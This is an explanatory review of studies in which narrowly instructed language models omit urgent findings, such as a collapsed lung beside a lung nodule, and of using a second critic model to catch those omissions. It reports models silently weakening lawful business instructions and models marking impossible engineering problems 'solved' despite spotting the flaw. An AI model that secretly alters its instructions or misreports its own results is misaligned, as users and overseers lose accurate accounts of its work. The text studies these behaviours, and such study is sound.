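# Using a second, open-ended AI reviewer to recover what a narrowly instructed model leaves out

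## Narrow reports, omissions and the idea of a second reader

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read scan descriptions, medical consultations and computer code and write reports on them. An organisation usually wants such a model to answer one question, and the report tends to cover only that question, even when the input contains something more urgent. One remedy is to give the report and the original input to a second model, with instructions to find what the first one left out.

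Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote short descriptions of chest scans that each contained a pulmonary nodule, a small spot on the lung that may or may not turn out to be cancer, and a second finding that needed immediate attention. In some scenarios the second finding was a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air has collapsed a lung and presses on the heart, and the patient may die without rapid treatment. When asked only about the nodule, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a clean work-up of it but left out the collapsed lung. When instructed to report all clinically significant findings, the same model reported the dangerous finding in every valid response. The narrow request made all seven models in the study report the urgent findings less often, with losses ranging from slight to total.

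In this case, the scan description is the source, the original input that the report is about. GPT-5 is the task model, which does the narrow job and writes the first report. Its output is a narrow report because an instruction or a format restricts it to one target. The missing pneumothorax is an omission, meaning something important in the source that the report does not mention. The request for all significant findings is an open instruction, used here to show that the model can report the finding and that the omission is not due to a lack of ability. The second reader is the critic, a separate call to the same model or a different one, which reviews the task model's report for what is wrong or missing.

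The definition of an omission depends heavily on the word "important". A collapsed lung clearly qualifies, but most sources also contain dozens of lesser facts, many of which a good short report leaves out on purpose. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the same clinical details for importance. Their agreement was 0.177, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, working from a written rubric, reached 0.662. Anyone who counts omissions therefore has to decide first what the report should have included.

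### Why models get narrow jobs

Shin gives three everyday examples of narrowness: a hospital routes a chest CT to a nodule detector, a regulator clears a product for one indication, or a clinician asks only whether a nodule is present. One reason for keeping reports narrow is that long ones cost more to generate and take much more time to read. Narrow products are also easier to certify, because a developer can test a nodule detector on scans with known nodules and a regulator can specify what the product may do, whereas no finite test set covers "everything that might matter".

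Software also constrains what a model reports, because the first reader of its output is often another program that expects fixed fields. A form for nodules might have fields for size, margins, density and lobe of the lung but none for a pneumothorax, so even a model that readily raises alarms would have nowhere to report one.

Shin concludes that narrow deployment is unavoidable because no deployed system can analyse every input exhaustively without cost. Computing cost alone does not justify this conclusion, because Shin's own remedy gives every source an open-ended second reading with one more model call. The arguments from certification and format are harder to rebut.

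### Why the reader does not see the gap

A clinician who receives the nodule report has no reason to doubt it, since every sentence in it may be true. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are hard to catch because, unlike false claims, they leave no passage in the output that someone can check against the source.

The opposite of an omission is a commission error, where the report states something false or altered. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and found that two of them wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. A doctor reading such a note can see at once that the examination is impossible. A missing drug allergy is harder to notice because the note contains no false statement about it.

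Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) describes omission as the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records.

An experiment suggests why people so easily mistake an incomplete account for a complete one. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, had 1,261 participants read about a school whose water supply was failing and recommend whether it should merge with another. Some read all seven points in the case, while the rest read only four, with the arguments for one side removed. This second group rated their information as no less adequate than the full group did, and they were slightly more confident in their recommendation (0.71 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). Consumer researchers call a similar habit omission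 neglect. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) notes that a cue about missing information can correct it, though someone has to provide that cue.

It is less certain whether trained reviewers find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that they may, because the reviewer must recognise what is absent. Fox and colleagues point to a study that fits this poorly. Physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which researchers had planted mistakes, and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the factual errors.

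### The human precedent

People with a narrow task also fail to report what is in front of them. One form of this is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed 192 observers a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and had them count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman walked through the game for five seconds, wearing a gorilla suit in some versions and carrying an umbrella in others. Forty-six per cent of the observers missed her. Expertise does not reliably prevent this. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, gave 24 radiologists a familiar search for lung nodules on chest CT scans and put an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of them (83%) did not see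 it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked directly at it.

Real findings are missed in the same way. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, review a study in which 33 of 50 radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a large breast mass. They also mention a case close to Shin's scenario, in which physicians using CT scans to confirm the placement of hardware before surgery missed a collapsed lung. They warn against giving every such miss the same name. If a reader knew that the object might be there, the failure was one of divided attention, and better training or selection of readers might help. They doubt that this would help with unexpected objects, and suggest alternatives including further review by people with different expectations or goals, who would play the same role as the critic.

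The similarity between people and models has limits. Simons and Chabris asked their observers up to four increasingly direct questions after the video, and only one person who failed to report the event at the first question did so at a later one. A model given an open-ended instruction can read the source again, which is more like replaying the video than questioning a witness. Shin claims only that the behaviour is similar, and thinks the mechanism probably differs.

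### How the second reader works

The basic arrangement has five steps.

1. The task model receives the source and a narrow instruction, and returns a narrow report.
2. A program sends that report to the critic along with the source. In Shin's test the task model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the critic was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the report and the original imaging description.
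3. The critic works under an instruction of its own. Shin's told it to flag any clinically critical finding that the report had omitted.
4. The critic returns an answer, which may be a list of missing findings, a yes-or-no verdict or a score.
5. A person or a program acts on the answer.

Every design needs the second step, because a critic that receives only the nodule report can check whether the report is coherent but cannot detect the pneumothorax.

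How much work the clinician has left depends on the form of the answer in the fourth step. A clinician can look up a named finding in the source within seconds. After a score of six out of ten, the clinician knows only that something may be wrong and still has to find it.

Shin's experiment stopped before the fifth step. It counted a finding as reported if either the task model or the critic flagged it, which corresponds to printing the critic's list below the report. A deployer could instead have the task model rewrite the report using the list, but the model may omit the finding again if the narrow instruction still applies. Or the system could hold the report until a person has reviewed it. Lin and Welch intend a similar use for their own detector, which would flag omissions before a summary reaches the clinician. If the output has to fit fixed fields, the critic's findings need a separate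 channel and someone to read it.

In clinical documentation, the second reader is usually called an "LLM judge". *One note in three* (2026), the audit of three AI scribes that accompanies the work of Fox and colleagues, describes it as a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. The approach is attractive because scribes produce so many notes that clinician sign-off is hard to sustain as a real check.

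### Two requests that both count as open-ended

People use "open-ended review" for two similar-sounding but different tasks: "report everything significant in the source" and "is anything missing from this report?"

With the first request, the model produces a list from the source, which a person or a program can then compare with the narrow report to see what the report left out. The second request directs the model to the report instead. To answer it properly, the model has to work out what the source contains, decide which of those things matter, look for each one in the report and return those it doesn't find. If the model answers only "nothing is missing", nobody can tell whether it did any of this work.

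Fox and colleagues argue that the second request gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from outside medicine in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had them either judge each word separately or write out all the words that fitted. Scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong inclusions and missing words. As model size increased, the judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the listing score from 0.26 to 0.48. The researchers also planted mistakes in finished lists and asked models to review them. The models caught wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page but has to redo the listing to find a missing one.

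Even with the first request, a model trying to report everything significant may leave things out, because listing is the weaker skill in these experiments. The advantage of that request is that the list is visible. The results also come from models that answered in one pass without extended reasoning, and reasoning closed the gap on the word lists.

Shin's critic falls between the two requests. Its instruction concerns what the report omitted, as the second request does, but it also names the kind of thing to look for, a clinically critical finding. Each source was also short, a nodule description with one dangerous finding beside it, so listing its contents takes almost no effort. But the fact sheets that Fox and colleagues drew up from transcripts of medical consultations held on average between 25 and 33 core items, depending on the set of consultations, and at that length a model can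 answer the second request without having done the first.

### Detection, false alarms and specificity

Two rates describe how well a critic works. The detection rate is the share of reports with a real omission that the critic flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound reports that it flags. Suppose a critic reviews 200 reports, 40 of which have a real omission.

| | Critic flags it | Critic does not flag it | Total |
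|---|---|---|---|
| Report with an omission | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound report | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The detection rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 16 out of 160, or 10%. Specificity, the share of sound reports that the critic correctly does not flag, is one minus the false-alarm rate, or 90%. Sixteen of the 46 flags are false, so a person who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong about a third of the time.

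A critic's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, since a critic that flagged all 200 reports would have a perfect detection rate and be useless. Fox and colleagues therefore give both rates for each judge, measuring false alarms on complete notes. The definition of a detection also matters. If any flag on a flawed report counts, a critic can get credit for a detection while naming the wrong fact.

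Shin measured specificity by running the critic on 24 scenarios that contained no dangerous finding besides the nodule. The critic raised a false alert in three, giving a false-alarm rate of 0.12 and a specificity of 0.88. With so few scenarios, one more or one fewer false alert would have changed each figure by about four percentage points.

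## How a narrow instruction makes a model leave out what it could report

A critic is worth paying for only if task models regularly leave out things that they could have reported. Shin calls this the inattentional gap and measures it by giving a model the same source under an open instruction and under a narrow task. For each item, the gap is

R(open) − R(task)

where R is 1 if the reply mentions the dangerous finding and 0 if it does not. Four outcomes are possible.

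| Open instruction | Narrow task | Gap | Does the item count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports the finding | Model omits it | 1 | Yes |
| Model reports the finding | Model reports it | 0 | Yes |
| Model omits the finding | Model omits it | 0 | No |
| Model omits the finding | Model reports it | −1 | No |

Shin excludes every item where the model omits the finding under the open instruction. The model may be unable to recognise those findings, so we can't attribute their omission from the narrow report to the narrow instruction. A model's overall gap is therefore the share of findings reported under the open instruction that the model leaves out of its narrow report.

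The exclusion can make the measure show a gap even when the instruction has no effect. Suppose a model mentions each finding at random, four times out of five, under either instruction. Of the findings it mentions under the open instruction, it would still omit one in five under the narrow task, so the measured gap would be 0.20. This hardly matters if a model reports nearly everything under the open instruction, as in Shin's text experiments, but it could matter for the images.

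### Nodules and traffic

The main text experiment used 64 radiology descriptions. Shin built them by combining eight descriptions of a nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, a widened aorta or free air under the diaphragm. Four models received each description under three instructions:

- The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.
- The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.
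- The strict instruction told the model to report only the nodule and to mention nothing else.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the dangerous finding. A mention counted only if both detected it.

Under the open instruction, all four models reported the finding almost every time. Under the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 9%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the strict instruction, no model reported it.

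The models usually did the job they were given. When Shin later repeated the focused condition and had the judges check the nodule work-up as well, it was complete in 91% of replies. In roughly seven out of ten cases, the two OpenAI models gave a complete work-up but left out the life-threatening finding.

The exact rates are uncertain. In the original run, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, so a warning at the end of a long work-up would have counted as an omission. In the repeat three weeks later, they read whole replies, and the OpenAI models' report rates were 19% to 20%, about twice as high, though OpenAI may also have changed the models in the meantime. Each dangerous finding also appears in eight of the 64 cases, so the cases are less varied than 64 separate findings would be. Allowing for that repetition, Shin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 23%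 for GPT-4o's original rate. Even the top of that range is far below the near-perfect rate under the open instruction.

The effect was weaker outside medicine. Shin wrote 36 driving scenarios that paired a vehicle ahead with a hazard, such as a child entering the road. When the prompt asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, the same four models still mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases. Even when the prompt told them to report only that vehicle, they mentioned the hazard in 8% to 33% of cases.

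Shin's explanation is that the driving hazards are more striking. That may be right, but asking for a vehicle's status is also a smaller request than asking for a detailed medical work-up. And a child in the road directly affects what the car should do next, while a collapsed lung doesn't change how a nodule is described.

### Objects on chest images

Shin's second experiment adapted the gorilla studies for models that read images. Shin pasted a yellow star or a translucent disc over the left or right lung in 12 chest images to make 48 test images. Shin then asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs carefully or to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

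While counting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star, but Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50% of images and Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. Under the open instruction, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of images. Results for the disc were similar. Mention rates ranged from 0% for both OpenAI models to 70% for Sonnet 4.6 while counting, and from 67% to 96% under the open instruction.

On the radiographs in the set, no model ever mentioned an object while counting but missed it under the open instruction. Since the open rates fall short of 100%, this would sometimes have happened if chance accounted for part of the gap.

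The wording of the open instruction is a bigger worry because it hints that the image contains something artificial. As a control, Shin showed the models 11 of the images with no object on them. No model reported an object while counting ribs. Under the open instruction, Haiku 4.5 still reported none, but GPT-4o reported one in 36% of the images. GPT-4o mentioned real objects more often, in 86% of cases, so it could tell the difference, though some of its correct answers were probably guesses.

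After the experiment, Shin audited the 12 images and found that two were duplicates of others, one was an anatomical drawing and one was a photograph of X-ray equipment. That left eight distinct radiographs. On those eight, the OpenAI models still never mentioned either object while counting, but the difference on the disc was no longer statistically significant for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

A star on a lung is harmless, so this experiment is more about unexpected objects than dangerous findings. In a pilot with unaltered radiographs, one model reported an enlarged heart under the open instruction but omitted it when counting ribs. Shin could not reliably measure the effect because the judges disagreed about real clinical findings and some models refused to read the images.

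### Short answers leave the finding out

The third experiment comes closest to explaining the omissions. Shin took 24 of the radiology descriptions and added zero to three specific questions about the nodule. The models reported the dangerous finding every time when there were no questions, but almost never when there was one.

Adding more questions did not hurt, and it helped the Anthropic models. Haiku 4.5 rose from 0% with one question to 88% with three, while the OpenAI models stayed at 0%. Replies also got longer, averaging 189 characters with one question, 435 with two and 1,046 with three, compared with 1,770 with no questions.

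Shin concludes that the best explanation is output scope, the breadth of what the model sets out to report. A model that answers one narrow question in a sentence or two has no natural place to mention a collapsed lung. A longer reply has room for a warning, and the Anthropic models sometimes included an explicit one.

Length cannot fully explain the omission, because the OpenAI models also left the finding out of their longer replies. The experiment changed the number of questions and the length of the reply together, so a cleaner test would keep the single question and ask for a long answer. If output scope is the cause, deployers face an awkward choice, because they want narrow reports largely for the short answers.

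### Large differences between models

Shin gave the same 24 descriptions to the flagship models of three companies. Under the two narrow instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding in 0% to 9% of cases, and GPT-5 never reported it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%.

The result for GPT-5 depends on very few replies. GPT-5 often used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty reply. After Shin discarded these, 21 pairs of replies remained for the strict instruction and only nine for the focused one. Even if GPT-5 mentioned the second finding one time in four, there would be about a 1 in 13 chance of nine omissions in a row. The discarded replies may also differ from the rest, since they came from the cases in which GPT-5 reasoned longest, and some of that reasoning may have been about the second finding.

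Shin takes the GPT-5 result as evidence that reasoning alone does not close the gap. The 21 strict pairs show only that reasoning did not lead GPT-5 to disobey an explicit order. Only the nine focused pairs bear on whether it leaves things out without being told to.

Opus 4.8, by contrast, reported the finding in 96% of cases under the ordinary focused instruction. One of its reports began with "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then tried to stop it with a harsher instruction not to mention any other finding or safety caveat, under which every such mention would count as a failure. Opus 4.8 still reported the finding in 96% of cases, and in repeated runs the rate stayed between 92% and 100%.

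Shin suggests that model families differ in how their training weighs following instructions against reporting dangers, and notes that only the companies can check this. Model size predicted little, as GPT-4o omitted about as much as the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. But family isn't a reliable guide either. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company as Opus 4.8, and neither reported any dangerous findings under the strict instruction.

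A model willing to override a dangerous instruction may also override reasonable ones, so a hospital takes a risk if it buys a model like Opus 4.8 and does without a critic. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instruction without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. On prompts about healthcare operations, the rate for the two Claude models was 65.4%.

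These are newer models than the one Shin tested, and nobody has shown that a single trait produces both behaviours. An important difference is that Opus 4.8 announced that it was departing from its instructions, while AlShikh counted only silent changes. Still, anyone who relies on a model to speak up should test what else it does when it disagrees with an instruction.

### Is the model only obeying?

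The obvious objection is that the models followed the prompt. Someone asked for a report on the nodule and got one, so calling the result blindness makes following instructions sound like a defect.

Shin has two replies. First, human inattentional blindness also starts with an instruction. Observers miss the gorilla because an experimenter has told them to count passes. Shin also cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity because they had been asked about ruling out melanoma. Shin argues that following the instruction is how the narrowing happens in both people and models, so it cannot be a rival explanation. Second, obedience makes the danger worse, because the more faithfully a model carries out a badly framed request, the more reliably it leaves out whatever the request didn't cover.

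The comparison with people works for the focused instruction but not for the strict one. Nobody told the observers in the gorilla experiment to keep quiet about anything unusual. If someone had, their silence would not have been evidence about their attention. Shin's strict instruction is an order of that sort, and the complete silence that followed is compliance. Those results are useful to a deployer because they show whether a model will break an order that endangers a patient, but they are weak evidence that a model leaves things out when it hasn't been told to.

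The focused instruction, by contrast, does not tell the model to leave anything out. A doctor who asks a colleague for a detailed nodule work-up expects to hear about a collapsed lung on the same scan, and the colleague could hardly justify omitting it because the question was about the nodule. The models also interpreted the request very differently, with rates ranging from 8% for GPT-4o to 96% for Opus 4.8. The rates would not vary this much if the wording alone determined what belonged in the report. The case for the inattentional gap therefore depends mainly on the focused results, which are also the ones where the rates vary most and the GPT-5 sample is smallest.

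None of this shows whether a model detects the finding and leaves it out or never takes it into account. Either way, the finding is missing from the report the clinician reads. But the remedies may differ, because a model that has detected the finding might mention it if the prompt or the form had a place for it.

### Models that notice a problem and do not report it

Several experiments outside radiology suggest that models often detect what they leave out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models pictures with requests that did not fit them, such as putting away "the computer" when several computers stood on the desk. OpenAI's o3 pointed out such problems in 31% of cases. When asked a yes-or-no question about the problem, it answered correctly 83% of the time. The 83% overstates how often o3 detected the problem, because guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no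 questions right.

In their next test, which is more informative, the researchers had the models write their reasoning and answers separately, and scored each part. GPT-4o identified the problem in 41% of its reasoning passages but in only 18% of its answers. The four smaller open models showed almost no difference, so they probably left the problem out because they hadn't spotted it. When required to ask a clarifying question, o3 and GPT-4o raised the relevant problem more than 94% of the time, although the requirement is itself a hint that something is wrong.

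*Hidden in Plain Sight* found this split only in the two proprietary models, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar one in 12 open-weight models that reason before answering. The study added misleading hints to questions and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and only in its answer in 0.5%.

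Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MixRea*, took the idea of inattentional blindness directly from the gorilla experiment. They put a clue in a short story, asked a question about something else and offered four possible outcomes, only one of which fitted both the question and the clue. The best of 21 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68% of the time and got every question right for only 43% of the stories. Depending on the model, 9% to 21% of the choices ignored the clue. But Cai and colleagues did not check whether each model could find the clue when explicitly asked for it. Some clues may therefore have been too subtle for the models to find, a possibility that Shin's exclusion rule is meant to rule out.

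Models show the same tendency in office work. *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise problems without prompting, describes a finance chief who asks for an "objective analysis" while mandating a 15% cost cut. Models tended to carry out such requests without challenging them.

Shin ran these experiments in June 2026. Companies have released stronger models since, but nobody appears to have repeated the nodule scenarios on them. Yang and Wang (2026) describe the nearest test in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other contained a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible, such as a load the beam could not have carried. The prompt did not warn the models about this, and each reply had to include a status of "solved"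 or "cannot solve".

OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 out of 90. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the warning that an engineer would see in the full reply.

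These results suggest that recent models are good at detecting when something is wrong, but that what they detect can appear in their prose and still be missing from the field that a program reads. The results don't show that the inattentional gap has closed, because a model has to deal with the flaw to solve an impossible problem properly, but it can describe a nodule well without mentioning the lung around it.

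### What a fixed format changes

Yang and Wang also tested a form that gave four Claude models the status "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", with fields for the type of defect and the reason. They ran it alongside the original.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, original form | Impossible problems rejected, new form | Valid problems solved, original form | Valid problems solved, new form |
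|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In the earlier runs, when Opus 4.8 failed to reject a flawed problem, it usually didn't mention the flaw either. The new fields may therefore have prompted it to look for flaws as well as giving it somewhere to report them. With the new fields, three of the four models also solved fewer valid problems. The gain for Opus 5 is hard to estimate because in three earlier runs with the original form it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems, far more than the 12 in the table.

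The counterpart on a nodule form would be a field for other urgent findings. It would cost much less to run than a second model, and it would suit a model that detects the pneumothorax but has no field in which to report it. Whether it would work on Shin's scenarios is unknown, and a deployer would have to check that the field did not make the nodule work-up worse or fill up with trivial remarks.

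Researchers have separately studied whether fixed formats make models reason less well in general, mostly using formats such as JSON, which arranges output into named fields that a program can read. The findings conflict. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that format restrictions can hurt reasoning and help with classification. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on eight tasks with three structured formats and judged each of the 24 combinations at two thresholds of statistical significance. In 43 of the 48 resulting verdicts, the format had no causal effect. The paper also cites earlier work in which structure made answers to medical questions more complete.

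Two papers suggest that the effect depends on the model. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that structured output lowers accuracy for most open-weight models but makes almost no difference to recent proprietary ones. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku fell from 80.7% with equally detailed prose instructions to 52.5% with JSON. Strong models can also lose a little accuracy on hard problems, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on competition mathematics, dropping from 96.2% to 91.0%. A weak model working near the limit of its ability seems to have little capacity left to handle the format.

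This research measures how well a model answers the question it received, so it offers little evidence about findings that nobody asked for. *The Format Tax* found that weaker models recover most of their lost accuracy if they reason freely first and fill in the fields afterwards. Reasoning first might also bring out the second finding, but the model would still leave it out of the completed form unless there was a field for it.

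## The experiment in which a critic recovered every omitted finding

A deployer can also keep the narrow prompt and the form and have a second model check the report. Shin tested this on 24 of the radiology descriptions, each of which paired one of four nodules with one of six dangerous findings. None of GPT-4o-mini's focused reports mentioned the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the critic, flagged it in all 24.

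Shin repeated the procedure and got 0 and 24 again in every run. The repeats make it unlikely that the result was a fluke of wording, but they don't add cases. The texts were the same, and the models ran at temperature 0, which makes replies to the same prompt nearly identical.

### Two models did the scoring

The judges were again GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and both had to detect a mention for it to count. They read the task model's report and the critic's reply separately, and a mention in either text was enough.

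GPT-4o-mini scored reports it had written itself, but Sonnet did not score its own replies. One judge's "no" was enough to record an omission, so if GPT-4o-mini missed warnings in its own reports, the starting figure of zero would be too low.

The agreement rate limits how large this error could be. The judges agreed on 88% of the narrow reports, so they disagreed on three of the 24. No report got a "yes" from both, so those three are the only ones in which either judge found a mention. Counting all three as reported would raise the starting figure to 3 out of 24 (12.5%) and still leave the critic with 21 recoveries. That starting figure would also be more in line with GPT-4o-mini's other results under the focused instruction, which ranged from 9% to about 20%.

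The score did not depend on how prominent the warning was. A critic's reply that opened with the collapsed lung would have scored the same as one that mentioned it after nine trivial remarks.

### Where p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ comes from

Shin compares the two conditions with an exact McNemar test, which suits yes-or-no results measured twice on the same cases. The test counts only the cases whose result changed. If adding the critic made no difference, a change from "omitted" to "reported" would be as likely as the reverse.

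All 24 cases changed from "omitted" to "reported". The chance of 24 heads in a row is (1/2)²⁴, or about 1 in 16.8 million. A two-tailed test also counts the equally extreme result of 24 tails, so

p = 2 × (1/2)²⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

The arithmetic is right, and the result is still clearly significant after Shin's correction for thirteen main comparisons. But the p-value is much less impressive than it looks. A mention in either text counted, so adding the critic could never turn a reported finding into an omitted one. A critic that recovered just six of the 24 findings would have given p = 0.03, which most researchers would call statistically significant. The recovery rate is therefore more informative than the p-value.

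### What 24 out of 24 supports

A perfect score on 24 texts is compatible with an imperfect critic. Suppose that the critic recovers a share r of such findings in the long run. Its chance of recovering 24 in a row is then r²⁴. The exact 95% interval extends down to the value of r at which that chance is 2.5%:

r²⁴ = 0.025, so r = 0.025^(1/24) ≈ 0.86

A critic that missed one finding in seven on average would still get a perfect score about one time in 40. The bootstrap, which Shin uses for intervals elsewhere in the study, cannot show this uncertainty because it resamples the observed results, and any resample of 24 successes also contains 24 successes.

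The lower limit of 0.86 also holds only if the 24 texts are independent trials. Each dangerous finding appears in four of them, each time with a different nodule, and a model that recognises free air under the diaphragm as an emergency will probably do so whatever the nodule looks like. If the four versions of a finding always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only six independent results, and the lower limit would be 0.025^(1/6), or about 0.54. The appropriate limit is probably between 0.54 and 0.86.

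Neither limit applies to other kinds of findings, because Shin wrote the cases rather than drawing them from hospital records. For evidence of a miss rate below 1%, a hospital would need about 370 varied cases with no misses. Shin advises treating the test as a demonstration rather than a full benchmark, which is a fairer description than "validated mitigation", the phrase used in the paper's introduction.

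### The control for false alerts

For the control, Shin combined the same four nodules with six harmless statements and ran the critic on the resulting 24 texts. Shin counted a false alert when the critic claimed that a specific critical finding was present but missing from the report.

The critic didn't invent an acute finding in any of the three false alerts, so it presumably exaggerated something that was in the text. Only one judge saw a false alert in a fourth text, and counting that one raises the rate from 0.12 to 0.17. The higher rate is fairer to compare with the recovery rate, because requiring both judges to agree works against the critic when counting recoveries but in its favor when counting false alerts. Even with only three false alerts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 3% to 32%.

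The control shows that the critic can tell a text with an emergency from a text without one. It does not test the case where the report already mentions the emergency. A good critic should then raise no alarm, which requires comparing the report with the source.

Neither set of texts required the critic to compare the report with the description. Every report in the first set omitted the emergency, and the second set contained no emergencies. A model that ignored the report and named any danger in the description could have gotten the same scores. A third set, with reports that already contained the finding, would show whether the critic was reviewing the report at all.

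### Three changes at once

Between the narrow report and the critic's reply, Shin changed the model, the instruction and whether the model had an earlier report to read. Any of these could have caused the improvement. Other experiments in the study tested some of the combinations separately.

| Model | Instruction | Reads the narrow report? | Dangerous findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Nodule work-up | No | 0% of 24 |
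| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nodule work-up | No | 48% of 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Open | No | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Open | No | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flag critical omissions | Yes | 100% of 24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Flag critical omissions | Yes | Not tested |

The two open results come from the experiment on the number of questions, which used the same 24 texts. They show that GPT-4o-mini could report every one of these findings without Sonnet's help once its instruction was changed. Shin's summary of the critic test lists the open result for comparison as "n/a".

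This comparison shows that a deployer does not need a second model for texts like these. A hospital could run GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the nodule question and once with an open instruction, and recover the same findings. No critic could have beaten the second run, because it had already reached 100%. To find out whether a critic adds anything, researchers would need harder texts on which an open instruction still misses some findings.

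### Did reading the report help?

Sonnet also reported every finding when it read only the description. This suggests that the critic succeeded by reading the source again, and that the narrow report contributed little.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, offer a way to separate these explanations. They had one model draft an answer and a second model review and improve it, then added two controls. In one control, the reviewing model answered the question without seeing a draft. In the other, it received the usual review request with a placeholder draft that had the right format but no useful content. Comparing the conditions separates the gains from solving the problem again, from the review format and from the draft's content.

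One of their tests used GPT-4o-mini as the first model and Google's Gemini Flash as the second, on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3% correctly, and after Gemini Flash reviewed the answers, 87.4% were correct. Nearly all of the gain came from having a better model answer the questions, since Gemini Flash scored 89.9% without seeing the drafts and 90.4% with the placeholder. It did slightly worse with the real drafts than with the placeholder, though the difference was not statistically significant.

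Programming problems gave a different result. The stronger model's success rate was 26 and 43 percentage points higher in the two pairs of models when it reviewed a placeholder program than when it solved the problem directly. It did worse with real drafts from the weaker model than with the placeholder. Ning and colleagues suggest that a concrete but flawed program ties the reviewer to its structure. When they reversed the roles, the stronger model's drafts generally helped the weaker reviewer, so a draft's value depends on its quality as well as on the task.

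The same subtraction gives only a rough estimate for Shin's texts, because the runs with and without the report used different instructions. Sonnet scored 100% in both, so by this estimate rereading the source accounts for the whole gain. A direct test would keep the critic's instruction but give Sonnet an empty report. If Sonnet still flagged all 24 findings, critique would not have contributed to the recovery.

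A narrow report could also make a critic worse by drawing its attention to the nodule, much as a weak program seems to keep a reviewer within the program's structure. Shin's results show no sign of this, but the texts were probably too easy to reveal it.

### Did a different model help?

Shin calls the critic independent, and it came from a different company than the task model. To test whether that mattered, GPT-4o-mini would review its own reports under the same instruction Sonnet received (last row of the table). If it also recovered all 24 findings, independence could not explain the recovery on these texts.

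A lower score would be harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini might be especially likely to overlook its own omissions, or it might be a weaker critic of any report. Distinguishing these explanations would require each model to review both its own reports and the other model's. If GPT-4o-mini had particular trouble with its own omissions, its score would drop only on its own reports.

### The emergency was already in writing

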